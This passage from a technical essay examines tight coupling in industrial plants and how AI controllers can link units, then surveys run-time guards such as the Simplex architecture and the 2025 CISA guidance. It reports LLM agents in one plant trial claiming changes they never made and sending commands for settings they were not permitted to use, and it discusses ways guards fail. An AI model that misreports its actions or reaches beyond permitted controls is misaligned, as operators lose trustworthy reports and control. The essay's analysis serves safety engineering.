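Dulac and colleagues claim that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of efficiency, but they don't quantify the loss. Perrow agrees that efficiency is often the reason for tight coupling. He contrasts Canada's reactors, reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient, with American ones that engineers scaled up from a naval design. Some coupling comes from the process itself. For example, a reactor core gives off heat after shutdown, and a designer can provide more time to remove that heat but can't eliminate it. Perrow's conclusion is strongest for plants with this kind of coupling,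 and much weaker where a company chose the tight link to save fuel or space.

### Near misses and aircraft carriers

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the competing views in a 1993 study of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained them better than the rival view that training, learning and a strong commitment to safety can prevent such accidents. Sagan added that organisations often failed to learn because groups within them protected their own interests. He later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

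Leveson and colleagues object that the near misses may show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. No nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, but that record doesn't settle the matter. Even a true rate of one accident every 20 years would be just within the usual 95% limit after 60 years without one. The number of independent protections left in each near miss would be more informative, since an incident stopped by the last protection is less reassuring than one that left four in place.

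The rival view comes from researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. According to SINTEF, La Porte and Paula Consolini reported more than 10,000 accident-free landings on US aircraft carriers in a typical six-month deployment. Aircraft touched each other about once in 7,000 moves on deck, or about once every 12 days at 600 moves a day.

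These researchers credit people more than equipment. Crew members had overlapping skills, watched one another's work and could step in when they saw a mistake. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing, although the navy has a strict chain of command. If this account is right, an organisation can be both centralised and decentralised, which Perrow doubted.

Leveson and colleagues reply that the carriers were already loosely coupled. During the peacetime exercises the researchers observed, crews could delay aircraft, divert them or cancel flying in bad weather. The technology had also changed slowly, and the crews understood it almost completely. They say the same of air traffic control, another of the researchers' main examples. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, without showing that others with the same habits had fewer accidents. Dulac and colleagues add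 that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

The objection is convincing for peacetime carriers, but the crews' habits are still useful, and the objection suggests when they will work. A junior sailor can safely stop a landing because the aircraft can usually fly round and try again, and there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

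A chemical plant has the same problem. If a tank separates the reactor from the column, an operator who suspects a fault can shut the column down while the reactor keeps running safely for a while. Without the tank, shutting the column down could overheat the reactor, so the operator may hesitate or ask permission. Buffers therefore make it safer to let the person nearest the fault act first. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, but only for faults that have a safe and obvious response.

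### Can anyone measure coupling?

Perrow admitted that he may have judged some systems on his chart to be loosely coupled partly because he knew they had few accidents. If so, their safety record can't also count as evidence for the theory. SINTEF reports the related objection that "tight coupling" and "interactive complexity" are too vague to test.

Leveson and colleagues cite accident rates as counterexamples. Perrow places mining and manufacturing low on his chart, but they note that mining is dangerous and that refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The manufacturing example fails because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. Mining isn't a clear counterexample either, because Perrow's theory concerns accidents from unforeseen combinations, and he attributes most mining accidents to ordinary, preventable failures. However,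 someone has to decide after each accident whether the combination was foreseeable, and they may decide in a way that favours the theory.

Leveson and colleagues make a better point when they object to assigning a whole industry a single position. Two refineries can have very different amounts of storage and shared equipment. Coupling can also change within a day. SINTEF cites Karl Weick's study of the 1977 collision between two jumbo jets at Tenerife airport, where crowding, poor visibility and misunderstood radio messages left the controllers with far less slack than usual.

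Engineers can measure one part of coupling directly by dividing the time before damage by the time people need to respond. A ratio below 1 means people can't act in time. If a reactor stops in the example plant, the ratio is 5 minutes ÷ 40 minutes, or 0.125, without a tank, and 65 minutes ÷ 40 minutes, or about 1.6, with an hour of stored feed. Each ratio applies to one link and one fault, so a plant would have a list of ratios instead of a single score.

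Complexity is harder to measure, because nobody can count unforeseen interactions in advance. A plant could record what share of its incidents followed a path missing from its earlier hazard studies. A high share would suggest that its engineers understood the plant poorly, although careless studies would produce the same result.

To test Perrow's theory fairly, researchers would have to score each plant's design before looking at its accident record, and compare only plants with similar hazards. They would also need a lot of data. Suppose loosely coupled plants have one major accident per 1,000 plant-years and tightly coupled plants have two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 23,000 plant-years in each group, or 1,000 plants of each kind for 23 years. They could get an answer sooner by counting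 smaller incidents, which are more common, provided that plants report them consistently.

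## How can AI control tie separate units together?

AI control can tighten a plant's coupling without any change to its pipes or tanks. With separate controllers for the reactor and the column in the example plant, a mistake by one controller affects one unit. But if one learned model sets the valves on both, a single mistake can affect both at once, however much liquid the tank between them holds. The risk depends on whether the AI advises operators, sets targets for ordinary controllers, or moves valves and fans directly.

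### What AI does in plants in 2026

Grid operators mostly describe using AI for advice. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 conference panel where California's grid operator described its AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. Every night, in under eight minutes, the agents check more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service and flag anything unusual. Staff make the final decision. Khuhro works for the company that built the system, so this is a supplier's account. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, lists two current uses there, a forecasting tool and a detector of odd market prices, and describes the rest as possibilities.

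Setting targets gives the AI more authority. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes software that since 2021 has chosen how much cooling air to supply. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, scores the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. In one pilot region, Meta's software cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies the method to the operating recipe of a chemical reactor, though only in simulation. The paper notes that people still typically run or supervise chemical processes.

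Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand because conventional automation could not manage them. Yokogawa, the supplier, trained an AI on a simulator, then had operators enter the settings it suggested, and then let it move the valves itself for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of operation. On an undated page, the supplier says the AI is now in routine use and uses 40% less steam.

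AI has directly controlled data centre cooling since 2017. Google had used AI to recommend cooling settings since 2016, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced these recommendations. Every five minutes, software on remote computers read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a local system checked and applied. The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below the old level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later.

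Those are the company's own figures. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving because it was not peer reviewed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts live tests at two other sites, which saved 13% and 9%, but does not count Google's controller as confirmed reinforcement learning. Coupling between units depends less on the control method than on how much equipment the software controls.

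Direct AI control still seems uncommon. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control. Eighteen had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had tried them on physical hardware or in a working facility. These counts are approximate because they classified each study only once, from its abstract.

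### One optimiser for many units

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model controls all 11 cooling units in a server room. It sets a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, 22 settings in all. The model learned from past operating records because it would not be allowed to experiment on live servers. According to the paper, most data centres still give each cooling unit its own controller.

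Suppose each of 11 separate controllers is stuck 1% of the time, independently of the others. At any moment there is a 10% chance that at least one is stuck, but only about a 3 in a million chance that four or more are. If one model runs all 11 units and is stuck 1% of the time, the chance that at least one unit is affected falls to 1%, but the chance that all 11 are affected rises from practically zero to 1%. As with the joined power lines, the shared system has fewer small failures and more large ones.

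The evidence for this link comes from an experiment, not from an incident in which failure spread along it. During 2,000 hours in a working data centre, the model saved 14–21% of cooling energy and never broke a safety limit. That is encouraging, but by the usual statistical test, a system that broke a limit about once every four weeks could also have produced this result.

Some researchers want optimisers to cover more of the plant. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) compares software that models only the server hall with software that also models the chillers supplying its cold water. Heat already links the hall and chillers, so a joint optimiser can balance them better, but it also allows an error in modelling one to directly affect the other.

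### Copies of the same model

Separate companies can also fail together if they run the same software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). It still grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from banking and healthcare services, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

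CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to an update that required a program on each computer to examine 21 inputs when the program received only 20. Trying to read the missing input, the program read a part of memory it should not have and crashed the computer. The mismatch dated from a release in February. Tests and several earlier updates had not exposed it because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it.

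The update was live for 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but it took ten days to bring about 99% of the affected software back online. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages, with a wait between them that acts as a temporal buffer. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected machines, and staff had noticed the crashes before the second, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

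This was not an AI failure, as CrowdStrike says the faulty content was separate from its AI. The claim that AI models could fail in the same way still rests on argument. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, argue that when many operators share a model, a single compromise can affect all of them. Only 23 of their 226 sources address failures spreading between systems, and they call this evidence "comparatively sparse".

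The same AI model can give a good answer at one plant and a bad one at another, but its copies are most likely to err together when their readings are similar. For example, a heatwave could push four data centres in one region above any temperature in their shared model's training records. If each copy has a 1% chance of a serious error and the errors are independent, the chance that all four err is one in 100 million. If 5% of each copy's errors come from a cause that affects all four, the chance is about one in 2,000.

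### Shared data and cloud services

AI models from different suppliers do not make independent decisions if they rely on the same sensor reading, because an error in it can lead them to make the same mistake. Suppose the level gauge on the example plant's tank freezes at half full while the tank drains. Because of the false reading, the AI controlling the reactor does not speed it up, and the AI controlling the column keeps drawing feed.

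At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that AI agents working in real time need guaranteed fresh data, because out-of-date data could lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures. He was not reporting an incident, but the tank example and the stuck gauges at Texas City and Buncefield make his warning plausible.

A correct forecast can also make separate sites act at the same time. Ullah and colleagues describe a production system that delays flexible computing until hours when electricity is forecast to be cleaner. If ten companies used the same forecast and each moved 20 MW of demand to 1 a.m., the grid would have to supply 200 MW more in that hour.

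Cloud control gives separate sites another shared point of failure. At Google's sites, the local system could take over with its older rules if the AI had to stop. This protects each site, but one where the AI had been saving 30% of cooling power would then need about 43% more than it had just been using. If one cloud fault returned several sites to their old rules together, the grid would have to supply all those increases at once. This risk, too, is inferred from how the systems work.

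### Actions that outpace operators

In the example plant, operators need 40 minutes to detect, diagnose and correct a reactor fault. An AI that acts every five minutes makes eight decisions in that time. If it controls 22 settings, it can make 176 changes, some of which may hide the original fault.

The Yokkaichi trial offers some field evidence that operators can struggle to follow such decisions. During the 35 days, operators called one manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nothing went wrong, and staff say they are now comfortable with it. Operators could return to normal control whenever they wanted, and separate safety equipment was in place as a backup. But an operator who has to phone a manager before intervening has less time left to respond.

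Thapa and colleagues argue that AI can act faster than people can check or approve, leaving actions that nobody has reviewed and nobody can reverse. Protective relays have acted faster than people for decades, and the trouble in the Iberian blackout was that manual voltage control was too slow. A fast action is easier to accept if it is simple and engineers have tested it in advance. Unlike a relay, which opens at a known setting, a learned model may choose a combination of settings that no engineer has considered.

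The same problem can affect advice. California's reviewers used to spend about 40 staff hours on each day's 700 or so outage requests, or more than three minutes per request. If the AI's summaries led them to approve most requests at a glance, they would still make the final decision but would check much less. Khuhro does not report that this has happened.

### Optimisation that counts slack as waste

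An optimiser will cut stock if its designers include the cost of holding stock in its objective but leave out the cost of running out. Suppose an AI manages the feed to the example plant's column, which uses 30 m³ an hour, and the reactor stops 50 times a year. Repair times average 2 hours and follow the exponential distribution used earlier to size the tank.

| Cover | Liquid in stock | Stoppages that outlast the stock | Number a year |
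|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 120 m³ | 14% | 7 |
| 3 hours | 90 m³ | 22% | 11 |
| 2 hours | 60 m³ | 37% | 18 |
| 1 hour | 30 m³ | 61% | 30 |

Cutting the buffer stock from 4 hours of feed to 1 makes the column lose its feed more than four times as often. The plant would look more efficient on most days, because it would hold less stock and the column would lose its feed only when the reactor stops.

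An optimiser with the right costs would not do this. If each hour of cover costs the same to hold, multiplying the assumed cost of running out by *k* changes the cheapest level of cover by 2 × ln *k* hours. So if 4 hours is the cheapest cover at the true cost, an optimiser that counts only 22% of that cost will choose 1 hour. Its designers could easily cause such an error by including lost production but leaving out burnt heater tubes. A manager with the wrong figures could make the same cut, but software could repeat it at every tank on the site within days.

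These figures are calculated, not recorded from an AI in operation, but real systems show pressure in the same direction. Gamble and Gao write that Google first kept its AI within a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings, and planned to widen the range to save more. Zhan and colleagues say ordinary controllers run conservatively to prevent overheating, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues call running computing and cooling separately "wasteful".

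The scoring formula that Zhan and colleagues use shows how a margin can lose its value. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the formula subtracts a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e^(*T* − *L*)),

where *T* is the temperature and *L* the safety limit. If both are in degrees Celsius, the logarithm is 0.69 at the limit, 0.13 two degrees below it and 0.007 five degrees below it. The model therefore gains something by staying a little under the limit but almost nothing from a larger margin, while faster fans always cost it points. If a room warmed by 1°C a minute after its cooling failed, a five-degree margin would give operators five minutes and a two-degree margin only two. The trial broke no limits, so the score worked in normal running, but it puts no direct value on time to respond.

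A goal that suits one vessel can also be wrong for another. The Yokkaichi AI holds the column's level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2%, because a steady level improves the product. If engineers gave the same goal to an AI running a surge tank, the tank would stop working as a buffer.

### How AI could loosen a plant

Saving energy doesn't always use up slack. Google's operators learned from the AI's advice that spreading cooling over more equipment saves energy. Suppose a room has ten fans and needs as much air as eight deliver at full speed. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so running all ten at 80% uses 36% less power than running eight at full speed. If one of the ten fails, the other nine can speed up to 89%, and nobody has to start a spare.

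Ullah and colleagues describe server scheduling software that instead saves power by packing work onto fewer machines, which concentrates heat and can create hotspots. Most tests of such software are simulations. Whether an optimiser spreads work out or packs it together depends on how the equipment uses power, so a good result with fans is weak evidence for servers.

AI may also find faults sooner. California's agents flag unusual outage requests before staff start work, and one monitors critical outages as conditions change. Ullah and colleagues cite a system at a very large data-centre operator that tunes the cooling and detects unreasonable operating conditions. These uses make earlier detection likely, but the results from Yokkaichi and the data centres measure savings of steam, water and energy, not how often a fault in one unit reached another.

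Forecasts could help a buffer tank cover longer stoppages without making it larger. Suppose the example plant's 60 m³ tank is half full when an AI predicts that the reactor will stop in two hours. Operators raise the reactor's output from 30 to its maximum of 33 m³ an hour and slow the column to 18, its lowest workable rate. The tank gains 15 m³ an hour and is full when the reactor stops. It can then feed the column at the slower rate for 3.3 hours, instead of the 1.7 hours a half-full tank would last. The share of stoppages that outlast the tank's supply falls from 43% to 19%.

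A false alarm would reduce the column's throughput by 24 m³ over the two hours. It would also leave the tank full, so if the column failed next, the reactor would have nowhere to send its product and would have to stop at once.

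## How can a plant be protected from its own AI controller?

An AI that wrongly predicts a reactor stoppage can fill the tank just when the plant needs the empty space. Engineers can't test every combination of settings that a learned model might choose, so many designs place a run-time guard between the model and the plant. The guard is a simpler, separately checked mechanism that limits or replaces the model's commands.

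### The Simplex design

One long-established guard is the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper entitled "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system ran. It has three parts:

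- An advanced controller, which may be an AI, runs the plant in normal operation.
- A baseline controller, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, can keep the plant safe.
- A decision module watches the plant and switches to the baseline controller before recovery becomes impossible.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) presents Simplex as a process-control design in which engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance. The safety argument doesn't depend on the advanced controller, which can therefore contain errors.

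*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the baseline controller also doesn't have to do the same job as the AI. In the example plant, an AI might keep the column's product pure while using as little steam as possible. The baseline controller only has to keep the level within limits and cut the heat if the feed stops. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an even simpler case, an aircraft system that uses a fixed roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground.

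Researchers disagree about how thoroughly engineers must verify the backup controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. This allows a more capable backup, such as an optimiser or a second neural network. Their case studies involve robots and aircraft. When a plant can use an ordinary level controller as its backup, advance verification is practical and leaves less to go wrong during an emergency.

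### When the guard has to switch

Suppose the reactor's product first collects in a 25 m³ vessel. If the AI wrongly shuts the outlet while 30 m³ an hour flows in, the level rises by 2% a minute. A safety system shuts the reactor down at 90%. The guard needs 1.5 minutes to detect the problem and switch, and the baseline controller needs another 2 minutes to stop the rise. To avoid the shutdown, the guard must start to act at

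90% − 2% × (1.5 + 2) = 83%.

The level reaches 86% when the baseline controller takes over. It would peak at 88% if the controller slowed the rise steadily over its 2 minutes, but a careful designer assumes the worst case, in which the level peaks at 90%.

A guard that checks only whether the next reading will be within the limit acts too late. When the level is 87%, it predicts 89% one minute ahead and lets the AI continue, although the baseline controller can no longer prevent a trip. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a paper on mobile robots, uses a better test, in which the decision module predicts the next state and switches to the baseline controller if that controller could not recover from that state.

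The right switching point also depends on conditions. If the level can rise by only 1% a minute, the guard can wait until 86.5%, and a guard fixed at 83% would take control from the AI unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by calculating the recoverable region for current conditions.

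The guard also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it returned control as soon as the level fell below 83%, the AI could push the level up again, and the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* requires a minimum period under the baseline controller first. In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which adds a way to retrain the neural controller and switch back to it. In a plant, operators could keep the AI disconnected until they knew why the guard had acted.

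### What a wrong reading does

The 83% figure holds only if the guard receives accurate, prompt readings and the level rises no faster than expected. The table shows how high the level would go if the 90% trip did not act.

| Condition | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Everything as designed | 90% |
| Readings arrive a minute late | 92% |
| Gauge reads 3 percentage points low | 93% |
| Level rises by 3% a minute | 93.5% |
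| Low gauge and late readings together | 95% |
| Gauge stuck at 80% | The vessel overflows |

The guard would have to act at 78% to allow for both the low gauge and the late readings. This caution reduces the buffer by 5% of the vessel, or 2.5 minutes of filling time.

A larger safety margin does not protect against a stuck gauge. If the level is at 80% when the gauge sticks, the vessel overflows ten minutes later, and the guard never acts because the reading doesn't change. A safety system with its own sensor would still shut the reactor down at 90%, but one that used the same gauge would fail along with the guard. The guard could also detect the fault by comparing the level reading with the flows in and out. If 30 m³ an hour is entering and nothing is leaving, a steady level reading must be wrong.

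### Other measures and the buffers they provide

| Measure | Kind of buffer | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each setting | Physical, blocks a signal | Harmful combinations of permitted settings |
| Limits on how fast settings change | Temporal | Faults that need a fast correction |
| Waiting period before a command acts | Temporal | Bad commands that nobody cancels in time |
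| Independent safety instrumented system | Physical, separate equipment | Hazards its designers did not consider |
| One-way data flow | Physical, blocks a signal | Bad advice that a person follows |
| Staged deployment | Temporal | Errors that appear only in rare conditions |
| Different models in different units | Physical, separate equipment | Errors in data that the models share |
| Return to conventional or manual control | Isolation of the AI, with redundancy | A plant state that the replacement can't handle |

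None of these is a spatial buffer, because a command is just as strong at the far end of a wire.

The guard needs to limit the total change as well as each single change. An AI that is allowed to change the reactor's feed by 1 m³/h every five minutes can change it by 12 m³/h within an hour. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) combines rate limits, which protect motors from abrupt changes in torque, with a simulation of every change before it reaches the machine and a prepared way to undo it.

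A waiting period suits production targets that change over hours. A ten-minute delay on a command to raise the reactor's output gives staff or a checking program time to cancel it. But with the same delay on a command to cut the column's heat, the heater tubes would run dry before the command took effect.

An independent safety system will let more accidents through if the AI needs it more often, even if the system itself is no worse. In the earlier example, the ordinary controller let the column run dry once in ten years, and the tubes burned out once in 1,000 years. If an AI lets the column run dry every year, the tubes burn out once in 100 years. A guard that stops nine in ten of the AI's mistakes would restore the original rate, provided the guard and the safety system fail independently.

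If the reactor and the column use different AI models, some errors will affect only one unit. But according to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a simple, reliable core component improves reliability more than diversity does. This favours spending a limited budget on a thoroughly tested baseline controller rather than a second AI model.

Staged deployment gives time to find errors, but a short trial reveals only the frequent ones. By the usual statistical test, 35 days without a dangerous command is still consistent with an average of one every 12 days. Each stage therefore needs its own protection, however well the previous one went.

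### A guard on a working plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested AI agents based on language models at a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In 14 runs, the agents had to raise either the air's dew point, a measure of its moisture, or the chamber's temperature. Every command passed through a guard that checked whether

- the agent was allowed to change that setting,
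- the value was within its permitted range,
- a person had recently changed anything, and
- the change obeyed limits on its size, on hourly and total change, and on the time between changes.

The guard refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setting the agent was not allowed to use, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Some of these commands may not have been dangerous. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setting they could use, so the agents learned this from refusals. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setting, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with another setting.

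The agents brought the air or temperature into its target band in 12 runs. The experiment had no unguarded runs for comparison, so it doesn't show how much damage the guard prevented. One drawback of the guard was that its limit on total change reduced how far the agents could warm the chamber. The full permitted range of the supply-air temperature would have warmed it by about 1°C, but the limit allowed only about half of that.

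In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had not made. One reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without sending any commands. A guard that only filters commands can't supply a missing one, but a Simplex baseline controller can make a needed correction itself. Operators also need direct readings from the plant, because the agent's account may be false.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes another system, which runs a machine that deposits thin coatings for X-ray mirrors. Its interlocks, which automatically block unsafe actions, apply equally to the AI agent and the operators' panels, so the agent can't avoid them by going through the panels instead. Nobody has yet tested this safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

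### What guards achieved in simulation

In the simulation study *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to imitate a slow optimiser that adjusts a pressurised-water reactor as electricity demand changes. The safety limit applied to the difference in power between the top and bottom halves of the core.

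Before each action, the guard simulated the network's plan for the next 30 minutes. If the plan broke the limit at any step, the optimiser took over. The table gives the results for the basic network. "Cost" measures how far the power distribution strayed from its target, relative to the optimiser.

| | Usual demand: runs within the limit | Usual demand: cost | Abrupt reversals: runs within the limit | Abrupt reversals: cost |
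|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 94.2% | 1.17 | 10.2% | 4.71 |
| Network with guard | 99.8% | 1.09 | 98.7% | 1.26 |
| Optimiser | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The optimiser scores 100% because Beja-Battais and colleagues limited these comparisons to cases it could manage. In cases where even the optimiser broke the limit, the guarded networks did about as badly. When demand reversed abruptly in those cases, the unguarded networks' violations were 10 to 24 times as large.

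The guard made the biggest difference during abrupt reversals, which the network had not seen in training. But the guard's predictions depend on an accurate model of the reactor, which is easier to provide in a simulation than for ageing equipment with faulty sensors. The design also differs from a standard Simplex design because its backup is a complex optimiser that can take up to a minute to find a single solution. Even so, the guarded network needed only 46 seconds of computing for a 48-hour run, compared with 312 seconds for the optimiser alone.

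Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a guard on a small simulated grid in runs of up to 200 steps. A learned controller lasted an average of 164 steps by itself and 188 with the guard. With the guard, the average peak line load fell from 92% of the limit to 89%. The controller's score also rose by about a third, so the guard did not visibly reduce performance in this test.

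The results don't support Malik's description of safety as guaranteed whatever the learned controller does. An average of 188 out of 200 steps means that some guarded runs ended early, and random actions with a guard lasted only 102 steps. The guard simulated only a short way ahead, and a series of individually acceptable actions can still lead to a state with no safe next step.

A guard also protects only what its designers specify. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a building that must sometimes limit its energy use at the grid operator's request. A filter divides the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time to determine how much heating to allow. With 10 kilowatt-hours left for two hours, for example, the average limit is 5 kilowatts. The building met every request and cut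 energy use or cost by up to 50% compared with a rule-based controller. But its temperature left the comfort range slightly more often than under the learned controller alone. The equivalent mistake in a plant would be to guard a reactor's power use but not its temperature.

### Teaching the AI to respect limits

Designers can also build limits into learning. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the AI's score when it breaks one. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) minimises

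operating cost + κ × safety violations,

where κ sets how much safety counts. Suppose an action cuts the operating cost by 12 units but adds 10 units of violations. With κ = 1 the AI gains 2 units by taking it, and with κ = 2 it loses 8. Softer limits make learning easier, because the AI can tell a small violation from a large one. But a penalty only makes violations less attractive, and *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that it gives no hard guarantee at each decision. One remedy it lists is projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

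Learning methods can also differ widely in how they trade energy savings against staying within limits. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), one simulated learning controller used 27.6% less energy than a rule-based one but left the comfort range in 37.8% of time steps. Another used only 2.4% less energy but left the range in 15.4% of time steps. The rule-based controller left it more often than either, in 46.6% of time steps. Comparing the two learning controllers on energy use alone would favour the one that left the comfort range more often.

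Restricting what the AI can choose may work better than only penalizing it for breaking limits. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* compares direct and restricted AI control of a simulated polymer reactor. When the AI set the flows and temperatures directly, the best of 288 trained versions broke limits in 1.54% of recorded states. When it could adjust only the steps of an expert's recipe and the ordinary controllers that follow it, the AI broke no limits in 50 batches. It also finished each batch over an hour faster than the original, hand-tuned recipe.

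So adding limits doesn't always reduce performance. In this case, the recipe supplied knowledge that the unrestricted AI had failed to learn. However, fifty batches without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6% per batch, and the paper reports no tests on real equipment.

### Checking a language model's plan in time

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a language model to plan responses to faults that ordinary automation can't handle. A separate program checks every plan by rules or simulation before the plant carries it out. If the program rejects a plan, the model can try again.

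These attempts use up process safety time. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a conservative controller or a person takes over after a set number of failures. *From Detection to Action* (2026) instead hands control to the safety system after a time limit. A time limit is safer because some attempts take longer than others. Suppose damage occurs five minutes after a fault, detection takes one minute and the backup needs two. That leaves two minutes for planning, enough for four attempts of 30 seconds but only one of 90.

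### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance is voluntary, and its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe practices.

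The guidance lists cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions" among the risks, along with poor data, models that become less accurate as a plant changes, false alarms and added complexity. Its firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also advises owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job.

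According to the guidance, it is better to push readings out of the plant's network than to give the AI lasting access to it. Where data must reach business networks, the guidance recommends one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", intermediate stores where staff can check what passes through. These measures stop an outside AI from becoming a permanent route for attackers. They suit an AI that predicts maintenance needs, but one that controls valves from a remote computer needs a way to send commands back. A company that wants an AI to control equipment directly while data flows only outward has to run the AI inside the plant's network.

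CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI changes control logic, they suggest adding points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state.

They expect every AI-enabled process to be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. Owners should set performance and safety thresholds for that return, and add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures and incident plans. Testing should begin on dedicated equipment, then move to realistic systems outside production, and reach the working plant only when those earlier tests are sufficient. Staff should also log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

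Other recommendations aim to keep the owner in control. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose AI features, let the operator disable them, and report signs that the AI can give improper advice. Owners should ask whether products can run without continuous internet access. Staff need to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration sensors and their own senses.

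The guidance covers most of the measures in the table but gives few numbers. It doesn't specify how quickly a fallback must act or how much stock must remain when it does, so engineers have to work these out from each plant's process safety times.

### Where safety standards stand

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the strict certification rules for critical infrastructure. The three standards documents they recommend, from the European standards body ETSI, cover cybersecurity, but a system that is secure against intruders can still send the column a harmful command.

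The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The standards bodies began work on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide them.

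A plant can use the established standards without certifying the AI itself. The plant's engineers assume that the AI may send the worst command its connections allow, at the worst moment, and show that the certified safety system would still prevent an accident. This is demanding, but they don't have to prove what a neural network will do.

### Can a person approve each command?

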